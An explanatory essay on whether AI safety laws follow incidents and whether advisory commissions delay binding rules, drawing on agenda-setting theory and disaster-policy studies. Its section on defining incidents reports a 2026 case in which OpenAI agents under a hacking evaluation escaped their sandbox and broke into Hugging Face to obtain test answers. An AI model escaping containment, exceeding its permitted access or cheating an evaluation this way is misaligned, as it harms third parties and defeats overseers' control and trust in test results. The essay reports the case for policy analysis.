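# Does AI safety reform depend on incidents, and do advisory commissions weaken the pressure for binding rules?

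## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI safety law consists of the legal duties that governments place on companies to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in September 2026, as the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local noted.

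Two claims recur in arguments about how binding safety rules come about. The incident claim is that they come mainly after an alarm or an accident. The long-grass claim is that governments appoint commissions or inquiries so that attention fades before they have to act. Its name comes from the British phrase "kick into the long grass", which means to put an awkward matter out of sight.

California's recent history shows why both claims need more precise definitions before anyone tests them. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies and a means of shutting their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group of experts. In July 2025 the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener,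 announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that a narrower bill, SB 53, would draw on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it that autumn. The following summer AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Some readers will conclude that the governor would not act on a risk that had not yet materialised, and others that the working group gave him a year's delay and a weaker law. Still others can point out that California had a binding statute before the breach, and that the experts' recommendations helped shape it.

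### Two claims, four forms

The weak form of the incident claim is that, other things being equal, reform (the adoption of a binding rule within some fixed period) is more likely if a relevant incident happened shortly before it. This would be false if comparable legislatures adopted rules at the same rate with and without incidents.

The strong form is that reform rarely comes without an incident, so P(R | no I) is close to zero. A few binding rules passed without an incident would be consistent with this claim, but many would refute it. The weak form can hold even if the strong form fails. For example, if an incident raised the chance of a law from 20 to 40 per cent, incidents would matter a good deal, but many laws would still pass without them.

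The share of AI laws that followed an incident shows very little about whether reform depends on incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives both 10 and 30 a day as the number of incidents and potential incidents it finds. At either rate, every new AI law follows some incident. A useful test would count a law as following an incident only if the incident was of the kind the law addresses and legislators knew of it. It would also include the incidents that no legislation followed, which are much easier to forget.

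The long-grass claim, that advisory commissions weaken the pressure for binding rules, has two forms. The attention form is that appointing a commission makes salience, the amount of attention that the media, the public or legislators give an issue, fall faster than it otherwise would. Counts of news stories or parliamentary questions could refute this. The postponement form is that a commission gives legislators a reason to put off a vote, whatever happens to public attention. Evidence for this would come from comparing bills that stall while a commission sits with similar bills that have no commission to wait for.

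An objection to one form of the claim may not apply to the other. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 research outputs and found that the charge of delay is common. It also cites the legal scholar Stutz, who doubts that a government can bury an issue whose hearings lead the news. That is a good reply to the attention form but not to the postponement form, because a legislature can wait for a report even on an issue that is in the papers every day, and inquiries usually take several years and sometimes more than a decade.

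The phrase "long grass" implies blame avoidance, which means choosing an action because it protects an office holder from being held responsible. But a commission can delay a law even if it was set up sincerely. One set up to avoid blame can also end up prompting reform, and Goodwin and colleagues also cite work by Resodihardjo in which inquiries redefined the problem and set off reform. Motives are mostly hidden, so effects are easier to study, and effects are what matter to anyone deciding whether to support a commission.

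### What counts as an incident

Broadly defined, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused real harm or a breach, or nearly did (a near miss). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a similar working definition and adds that there was no consensus on the term as of July 2025. The July 2026 breach shows how much the competing definitions differ.

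OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox without internet access, but they escaped through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The breach meets this definition. The database, a public archive, records it as a single event of 11 July 2026 (*Incident 1604*), with 12 source reports, and lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face among the harmed parties.

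The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which requires actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its monitor uses language models to sort news stories into the two classes. The monitor labels *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) an "AI incident" on the ground that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, with a notice that the entry is not an official OECD view. The same breach has two more entries, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Anyone who uses the number of entries to measure how many incidents preceded a law will therefore count the most famous incidents several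 times.

Statutes define incidents more narrowly than the OECD does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's wording has neither adjective. The Act's wording would probably exclude an intrusion that Hugging Face contained, although the intrusion might still qualify under the Act's separate category of serious harm to property.

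California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine its four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the breach met none of them. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find every element of this category arguable and the last one the hardest to meet. Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, was firmer, telling a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission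 Local.

So the same event is one incident in an archive and at least three in a news monitor. It may not count as an incident under European law, and it isn't reportable in the state where it caused the most political trouble. The broad definition is more useful for the incident claim, because an event can alarm legislators even if no statute requires a company to report it. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also exempts these reports from California's public records law. This would make the legal count hard to obtain, and incidents the public never hears about are unlikely to create public pressure.

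The term "near miss" also needs a boundary, or it would cover every software bug. Atherton and McGregor's test is whether it took outside intervention to prevent harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The Hugging Face breach is hard to classify because it did real harm to one company and was also a near miss with respect to something much worse. In that second respect it was a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but short of catastrophe. Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called the breach a "warning shot," according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

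Some harms can't be traced to a single event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for deciding which incidents deserve urgent attention to ten cases, and had trouble with what they call standing conditions, which are continuous, low-level harms across a large population. Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If a law responds to such a condition, there is no date from which to measure the legislature's response. Researchers ought to decide how to code such laws before looking at the results, because that decision determines whether the laws count for or against the claim that reform depends on incidents.

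### What counts as a binding rule

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that someone can enforce by penalty or court action. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or makes materially false statements about compliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

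An agency writes regulations under power granted by a statute, and regulations within that power are as binding as the statute. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to grant such power over incident reporting, so that officials can adjust the details without a new act each time.

Executive orders rank lower on the scale. A US order primarily binds federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing statute allows it, and the next president can revoke it. President Biden's October 2023 AI order imposed reporting duties on developers under the Defense Production Act, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

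Company pledges are at the bottom, since nobody can enforce them unless a contract or a law on deceptive conduct applies. The safety pact that Wiener and his colleagues asked AI companies to form in September 2026 would belong here. So does the industry self-regulation that AI executives endorsed in Washington later that month. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts that self-regulation with California's statutes.

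SB 53 also mixes the categories. It requires large developers to write and publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, so the company chooses much of the content and the state enforces the duty to have a plan. Binding rules can also differ in how strict they are. SB 1047 and SB 53 would each count as one law, although only SB 1047 had audits and a shutdown requirement. A study that counts laws can therefore miss an effect on their strictness, which is often what the political fight is about.

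### Five kinds of body

Calling a body a "commission" does not reliably show what it can do. Some regulatory agencies are also called commissions, and some advisory commissions are called boards or task forces (Straus 2025, *Congressional Commissions*). Straus defines a congressional commission as a temporary body, established by Congress, that advises or commemorates, reports to Congress, and has at least some members appointed by members of Congress. By his count, Congress has created more than 170 of them since 1989.

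| Body | Who appoints it | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advisory commission | A president, governor, minister or legislature | Only if its founding statute grants the power; most rely on cooperation |
| Public inquiry | A government minister | Yes if statutory, no if non-statutory |
| Legislative task force or select committee | A legislature or its leaders, from its own members | Select committees usually can; task forces usually cannot |
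| Standing accident investigator | The government, under a permanent statute | Usually yes |
| Standing scientific panel | A government or an international organisation, for fixed terms | Usually no |

None of the five can make law by itself. An advisory commission, such as Newsom's working group, studies a policy question. A public inquiry is set up to explain a particular failure. Goodwin and colleagues report that Britain averaged about four public inquiries a decade from 1900 until the 1980s and had 24 under way or announced in September 2025. Unlike the members of either, select committee members vote on any bill that results.

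It matters whether an investigator can compel evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a standing accident investigator, can subpoena records after a plane crash without the airline's consent. After the Hugging Face breach, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

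The claim that governments appoint commissions to delay action applies mainly to temporary bodies. An accident investigator or a scientific panel, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, already exists when public concern rises, so a government cannot gain time by appointing it, though it can still announce that it will wait for the findings.

### Why the claims are hard to test

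AI incidents cluster where companies deploy the most capable systems. Legislators in those places tend to be thinking about AI already, so a law that follows an incident might have passed anyway. Commissions raise a similar difficulty, because governments appoint them when pressure is already high. Goodwin and colleagues cite a study by Thomas and Cooper in which the decision to hold an inquiry depends on how relatable the victims are, how visible the failings are and how blameworthy the conduct is. Attention usually falls after a peak, with or without a commission, so anyone who simply compares attention before and after would attribute to the commission a decline that was coming anyway. But if governments hold inquiries into the gravest failures, and grave failures produce more law, inquiries will look more productive than they are. These problems arise because nobody can observe what would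 have happened otherwise. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both may be right, but researchers cannot check, because Newsom did not sign the bill. They can only look for the closest substitute, such as a similar state, a similar disaster without an inquiry, or a commission whose timing was partly due to chance.

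## Why might reform wait for a shock?

Legislatures can regulate a danger before anyone is hurt, and engineers, officials and campaigners give them plenty of warnings. The claim that reform depends on incidents therefore needs an explanation of why legislators would so often wait. Political scientists have developed four theories that bear on this, and in all of them limited attention is a large part of the explanation.

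The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon observed that people give conscious attention to only one thing at a time. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) applies his idea to governments. Thousands of issues can move forward at once as long as each stays with its own small community of officials, lobbyists and experts. But Congress and the president take up only a few prominent issues at a time, and major changes tend to happen at that level. Anyone who wants a major new safety law therefore has to make it one of those few issues. A disaster can do that, but the theories differ over what else can, and over what has to be ready when Congress and the president turn to the issue.

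### Kingdon: problems, solutions and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the US federal government to learn why officials take some subjects seriously and neglect others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of each other.

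In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. They may notice a worsening statistic, hear complaints about a programme, or react to a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years. A proposal tends to survive if it is technically workable, fits the specialists' values, and looks affordable and acceptable to the public. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and changes of personnel after elections.

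A policy window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream. An accident can open one, but so can a new president. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when the annual budget is due or a statute that Congress has to renew is about to expire. Policy entrepreneurs, who are advocates willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, then try to join the three streams by attaching a proposal they already have to the problem of the moment and finding politicians who would gain from acting on it. They have to act quickly because windows are often brief, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in their account of the framework.

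One of Kingdon's cases involved no disaster. Around 1970 the Nixon administration was looking for a response to rising medical costs. Paul Ellwood, a physician, had been promoting prepaid medical groups, which became known as health maintenance organisations, so he had an idea ready when officials wanted one. Congress passed a law to support such groups in 1973.

If Kingdon is right, binding rules appear soon after a policy window opens, and only where somebody has already worked out a usable rule and enough politicians want it. If no proposal is ready, a shock should produce speeches and hearings but no statute. Kingdon also thought that disasters rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves. They matter mainly when they confirm a worry people already had, or follow similar events closely enough to look like a pattern. His account would be less credible if legislators regularly passed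 detailed rules that nobody had proposed before the event, or if laws passed at the same rate whether or not the politics had shifted.

His theory mainly explains how a subject reaches the agenda, but a bill on the agenda can still fail, as SB 1047 did in California after passing both houses.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long stability and sudden bursts

Kingdon's account also does little to explain why most policies hardly change from one year to the next. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats this "stability problem" as a limitation of the streams framework and uses punctuated equilibrium theory to address it, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993).

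The theory starts from the policy monopoly, in which a small group of institutions and interests controls an issue and a simple, attractive image of the policy keeps outsiders apathetic. American civilian nuclear power was once such a monopoly, supported by an image of economic progress and technical expertise. As long as people accept the image, the monopoly withstands pressure for change. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this negative feedback to a thermostat, which counteracts changes in temperature.

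The monopoly weakens when opponents change the image, as they did when they associated nuclear power with danger and environmental damage. They can also take the issue to a different venue, such as a court, another congressional committee or a state government. New participants then feel entitled to intervene. Most of them want change, and each success attracts more of them, so a modest change can lead to a large one through positive feedback. Attention later fades, but the new laws and agencies remain and often become the basis for the next period of stability.

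Institutional friction makes the pattern sharper. Friction is the difficulty of turning a demand into a decision, and it depends on how many committees, majorities and possible vetoes a proposal has to get past. A little pressure produces a small adjustment when friction is low, but when friction is high, nothing changes until enough pressure has built up, and then the change is large. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson compared what Americans told Gallup was the country's most important problem with what federal institutions did over the same period. The amount of friction in each institution accounted for most of the pattern in its output. Since public priorities were the same for all the institutions, this is decent evidence that some of the unevenness comes from government rather than events.

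The best-known evidence comes from budgets. If a government adjusted every budget line in proportion to many independent pieces of information, the annual percentage changes would form something close to a bell curve. Real budget changes have a much taller peak, because most lines hardly change, and much fatter tails, because a few change enormously. Jones and colleagues (2009), in *A general empirical law of public budgets*, found this shape in many Western democracies, parliamentary and presidential, at different levels of government. They described it with a power function, in which the share of changes larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α were 2, changes larger than 2x would be a quarter as common as changes larger than x. On a bell curve, changes of more than six standard deviations are less than a millionth as common as changes of more than three.

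The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. Researchers often identify a power function by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line, but other fat-tailed distributions can look nearly straight too. Fatke, Breunig and Bryan Jones urged caution about such plots in a 2020 article, which PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises.

The distribution of budget changes can't show whether reform depends on incidents, because it contains no information about what caused the large changes. It would look the same if an accident had preceded all of them or none. Budgets also aren't rules, since a legislature can increase an agency's funding without giving it any power over companies.

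Baumgartner and Jones think a burst of policy change can happen without a disaster. They compare the process to a pile of sand, where grains falling one at a time can eventually set off a landslide. Baumgartner and colleagues write that a burst can follow either "a mighty blow" or minor events that add up over time. In their example of American crime policy, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together in the late 1960s, while crime was increasing and riots were breaking out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot tell which of the three kinds of attention set off the others, because each fed the rest.

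Attention is not enough by itself either. Baumgartner and colleagues call access to the agenda a precondition for major change, and add that reform is often weakened when the time comes to decide. Their theory predicts long periods of minor adjustment followed by several binding rules close together, but it doesn't predict when those rules will come. It would count against the theory if safety rules in most fields tightened steadily, in proportion to the evidence of harm, or if large reforms often arrived while the image, the venue and the level of attention all stayed the same. The role of venues fits the way American states have moved ahead of Congress on AI, since advocates who fail in one venue can try another.

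### Birkland: what an event needs in order to matter

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. It covered disasters, but also powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policymakers. Birkland (2018) argues that this is too broad. Thomas Birkland had already proposed a narrower definition in the 1990s, when he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for *After Disaster*. For him a potential focusing event meets four criteria:

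- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The last criterion explains much of an event's political force. Officials and companies that hear about a failure first can prepare an account of it, and perhaps a modest remedy, before anyone else asks questions. They get no such head start with an earthquake, but an AI developer does if it finds a breach in its own logs and announces it weeks later. Because the event must be sudden, the definition excludes the continuous, low-level harms that Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, however many people they affect. Near misses can qualify, because an event may count for the future harm it reveals.

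Even an event that meets all four criteria has no effect unless people use it. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the events he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Events could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to expand the issue or contain it. The outcome depended partly on the policy community, meaning the organised groups and experts who work on a hazard. In the years Birkland studied, American earthquake policy had seismologists and engineers who could urge Congress to adopt better building standards. Hurricane policy had no comparable group, so debate after a storm focused much more on relief for victims. Oil and nuclear power had organised advocates on both sides, and industry had good reason to keep the discussion narrow.

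In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland turned this into a sequence. An event draws attention, groups mobilise and debate what went wrong, and legislators may then adopt a new policy. The process can stop at any step. If nobody debates the causes, a law may still pass, but there is little reason to think it deals with them. If a debate ends without a law, people can still use its ideas after the next event.

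Birkland would therefore expect binding rules mainly where an organised group was already promoting a proposal. If events that met his criteria produced new rules just as often in fields without such a group, he would be wrong about the mechanism. His work is good evidence for the weak form of the incident claim, that a recent incident makes reform more likely. It can't establish the strong form, that reform requires an incident, because a researcher who starts from disasters will miss the laws that passed without one.

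The same limit applies to a recent argument about AI from Chatham House, a London research institute. Drawing on three earlier crises and interviews with experts, it argues that breaking the deadlock over global AI governance will probably take a significant disruption. The three cases can show how governments respond to a crisis, but not that only a crisis would have made them act. Chatham House is more convincing when it argues that a crisis does not guarantee reform. It finds that the result depends on how leaders frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether institutional pathways exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. It also judges that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Birkland makes a similar point about advocates.

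### Downs: why interest falls away

An event may open a window for reform, but the window can close as public attention fades. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, proposed an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is very confident that somebody can solve it quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, and another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

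Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to have three characteristics: most people do not suffer from the problem directly, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold public attention once the dramatic events stop. Many AI harms have the first two, but it is much less certain that AI will stop exciting people.

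The cycle gives reformers a reason to hurry, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that Downs does not say whether government acts before or after the public realises the cost. A bill may fail if legislators see the cost before they vote, but if they see it only once the law is in force, there is already an agency with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it.

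Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, such as the founding, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. The share of an area's activity that fell in its peak ranged from 29 per cent for natural resources to 67 per cent for the environment. The peaks came during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern, as one would expect if governments act while the public is paying attention.

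Activity declined after the peak, but not to its old level. In five policy areas it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. That figure is rough, because it includes education, where activity peaks in the last decade of Peters and Hogwood's table, leaving no later data to measure. Peters and Hogwood also concede that governments can reorganise an agency without changing its policy. Still, the increase is consistent with Downs's claim that new institutions almost always outlive the interest that created them.

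On this theory, the best time for a binding rule is the stage of alarm, before the public recognizes the costs of solving the problem. The theory would be weaker if legislatures passed most safety laws years after interest had faded, or if problems with all three of Downs's characteristics stayed prominent for decades. Downs allows that alarm can begin "for other reasons" than a disaster. He also doesn't treat a disaster as enough to bring reform, since most of his cycle describes how alarm fades while the problem remains largely unsolved.

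### Can anyone recognise a window before a law passes?

Critics object that these theories, especially the idea of a policy window, can explain any outcome afterwards but predict very little. If a law passes after an accident, an analyst can say that the window was open and a skilful entrepreneur used it. If no law passes, the analyst can say that the window had closed or that the streams were not ready. If the only sign of an open window is that a law passed, then "laws pass when windows open" is true by definition and doesn't help predict when a law will pass.

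Some scholars who use Kingdon's model share this worry. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, writes that the model's flexible concepts fit most contexts, which is both why it is popular and its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) write that we cannot be certain in advance who the actors in the streams are. A similar complaint applies to Downs. Peters and Hogwood found him ambiguous about whether his cycle covers most major domestic problems or only some, so a defender can always say that an issue that stayed prominent was never one the cycle covered.

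Birkland has a good reply for events. He calls them *potential* focusing events because his criteria describe only the event, not what followed. A researcher can therefore list every event that meets the criteria, including forgotten ones, and count how many led to hearings or laws. Kingdon has a partial reply too, since the dates of elections, budgets and expiring statutes are known years ahead. That helps with scheduled windows, but not with those opened by accidents, which are at issue here.

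Baumgartner and Jones accept that they cannot predict when a burst of policy change will happen. They predict the shape of the whole distribution of changes, and a set of budgets whose changes followed a bell curve would have refuted that prediction. The theory survived this test, but it offers very little help in predicting whether a particular bill will pass after a particular breach.

*Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), by Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer, recasts the streams model as a set of testable hypotheses. It proposes that a problem opens a window when it threatens policymakers' chances of re-election, and researchers can look for signs of that threat in polls and press coverage before any vote. It also separates the window in which a subject reaches the agenda from a later one in which its supporters have to assemble a majority. This distinction fills much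 of the gap that Kingdon left between agendas and laws. Under it, SB 1047 would count as a success at the earlier stage and a failure at the later one.

Researchers have not yet tested these hypotheses on enough cases to settle whether they are true. Travis and Zahariadis showed in 2002 that the streams could be turned into variables in a statistical model, but they studied American foreign aid. Jones, Peterson and colleagues reviewed 311 articles that applied the framework between 2000 and 2013 and found mostly qualitative work. Such case studies usually start with a reform that happened, so they include few accidents after which the legislature did nothing even though the public was alarmed and an advocate had a bill ready.

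## Do disasters usually lead to new safety laws?

Most disasters do not lead to a new safety law. Many famous safety laws did follow a disaster, but disasters are far more common than major laws. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. It adds that the belief is so widespread that it "remains virtually unexamined" (quoted in Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, *Recalibrating risk*, 2017). A few researchers have examined it, with mixed results. *When do disasters spark transformative policy change and why* (CNDS, 2022), an interview from a Swedish centre for research on natural hazards, still describes the systematic evidence as relatively limited.

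### Why a list of famous reforms is not enough

Suppose a researcher divides the history of safety policy into 500 periods, each covering one hazard in one country for five years. For each period, she records whether a major disaster happened and whether the legislature then adopted a binding rule. The table gives results for two imaginary worlds.

| Invented numbers | World A: new rule | World A: no new rule | World B: new rule | World B: no new rule |
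|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 20 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| No disaster | 46 | 414 | 30 | 270 |

A historian who studies only the laws that followed disasters cannot tell whether disasters make new laws more likely. Suppose 20 laws followed disasters in each of two worlds. In World A, a law followed half of the disasters but only 10 per cent of the quiet periods, so disasters matter a great deal. In World B, the rate is 10 per cent for both, so disasters make no difference. To tell the two worlds apart, the historian also needs to count the disasters that no law followed.

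The share of laws that followed a disaster doesn't show whether disasters make laws more likely. Disasters have no effect in World B, yet the share is higher there (40 per cent, or 20 of 50) than in World A (30 per cent, or 20 of 66), because World B has five times as many disasters. The bottom row also bears on the strong claim that reform rarely comes without an incident. In World A a disaster makes a law five times as likely, yet 46 of the 66 laws came without one.

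Much of the writing on crises and reform draws on cases where reform followed a disaster. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that durable governance regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone", citing Chernobyl, the 2007–08 financial crisis and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. In *Silver Linings*, Matejova traces how oil spills can force institutions to change course, but she draws on some of the most influential spills in recent history. Such examples would exist whether or not disasters usually lead to new laws. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, mentions two treaties that governments negotiated before any major disaster, the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty.

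### What happens across hazards, countries and votes

*Policy Shock*, by Balleisen and colleagues, examines how crises change regulation, not whether they do. It covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, and Balleisen and colleagues say they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. They found that responses ranged from "cosmetically masking inaction" to stricter standards, new transparency duties and reorganised agencies. A study that recorded only whether a government responded would count all of these as the same result. Balleisen and colleagues also suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy did not produce significant regulatory change, and that the Acid Rain Program of the 1990 Clean Air Act came without a crisis. The book does not give a rate at which crises lead to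 regulatory change.

Birkland compared entire fields of policy and found that heavy damage and news coverage generally went with more attention to the problem, according to *Thomas A. Birkland*, the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of his research.

The policy response to that attention varied by field, most sharply between earthquakes and hurricanes. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, listed 15 earthquake laws and programmes, from California's 1933 act on school buildings, which followed the Long Beach earthquake, to measures that followed the 1994 Northridge earthquake. He found only one hurricane with as much influence on state policy, Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. Florida then changed its building code and its enforcement of the code, and created a catastrophe fund. In 2004, Congress set up a national programme on wind hazards, 27 years after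 the earthquake programme it was modelled on.

Earthquake policy has a stronger professional community behind it, and Birkland points out that people also have more reason to prepare for earthquakes in advance because nobody can forecast them, whereas a hurricane warning gives people time to leave. Engineers can also make a building withstand an earthquake, but protection against hurricanes relies on restricting where people build, which property owners generally dislike.

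Birkland's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it starts with the laws and gives an event for each. He matched two 1986 Californian laws to the previous year's earthquake in Mexico City, and the 1977 national act to "various" earthquakes, including one in Alaska 13 years earlier. By matching this loosely, a researcher could find an earthquake for almost any law. The comparison with hurricanes is more informative, because a similarly generous search found only one storm.

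In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland also counted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Of the 376 stories about hurricanes, 13 were not about a particular storm, compared with 210 of the 345 stories about earthquakes that were not about a particular earthquake. Mitigation, which means reducing the damage from future disasters, came up in 16 per cent of the stories about a particular earthquake and 4 per cent of those about a particular hurricane. Earthquake specialists therefore had a public discussion of future risk to build on before the next disaster.

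Even where Congress passed laws, prevention got little money. Under a 1988 act, states received federal mitigation funds only after a disaster, and until mid-1996 these funds came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, a programme to fund mitigation before disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from a 2001 earthquake, but the Bush administration cancelled it that year. Birkland thinks the programme was easy to cancel partly because it was an executive initiative that no statute required.

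A disaster can influence laws years later, as happened in aviation security, another field in Birkland's book. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, and Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act in 1990. Congress tightened security again after TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, although investigators later blamed a fuel tank rather than a bomb. Some measures Congress adopted after 11 September 2001 drew on debates that followed those earlier events. A study that looks for laws only in the first year or two would miss this delayed influence, but over several decades almost any law can be matched to an earlier disaster.

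*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years, using data on 10,976 natural hazard events, including those that led to no reform. After allowing for income levels, it found that countries with more events, or with more deaths, people affected and economic losses, had generally not improved their policies for reducing disaster risk more than other countries.

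This is strong evidence against the idea that disasters usually bring reform, but some may still do so. The events average about 16 per country per year, so most were not rare, and one extraordinary flood that led to a law could go undetected among thousands of ordinary ones. The study also counts only measures to reduce disaster risk. It therefore leaves out changes like the one in Japan's energy policy after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, an example Daniel Nohrstedt gives in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021).

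Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, examined 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen came soon after one of five disasters: toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Kahn compared how each representative voted on those 15 with how the same person voted on other environmental measures that year. On average, representatives were less likely to take the pro-environment side after a disaster. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward it.

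*Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) reports Kahn's explanation that environmentalists respond to disasters by proposing stricter measures, which lose the votes of moderates who would have backed a mild bill. Support can therefore fall even when regulation increases. Kahn also used votes that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected as key. That selection omits the House's 375–5 vote to pass the oil-spill bill after the Exxon Valdez spill. His result is therefore better evidence about how disasters affect votes on stricter measures than about whether they lead to any new law.

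In Kahn's appendix, the pro-environment side won seven of the eight votes that followed chemical or oil disasters, but only one of the seven that followed nuclear accidents. The sample is small, and several votes concerned the same bill, but the difference fits Birkland's finding that fields respond differently. One of the wins came a year after Bhopal, when the House voted 212 to 211 to make polluters report hazardous emissions publicly.

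### Laws that followed a disaster

In the United States, 71 adults and 34 children died in the autumn of 1937 after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Its manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. Under the 1906 law then in force, companies could sell new drugs without government approval. In June 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

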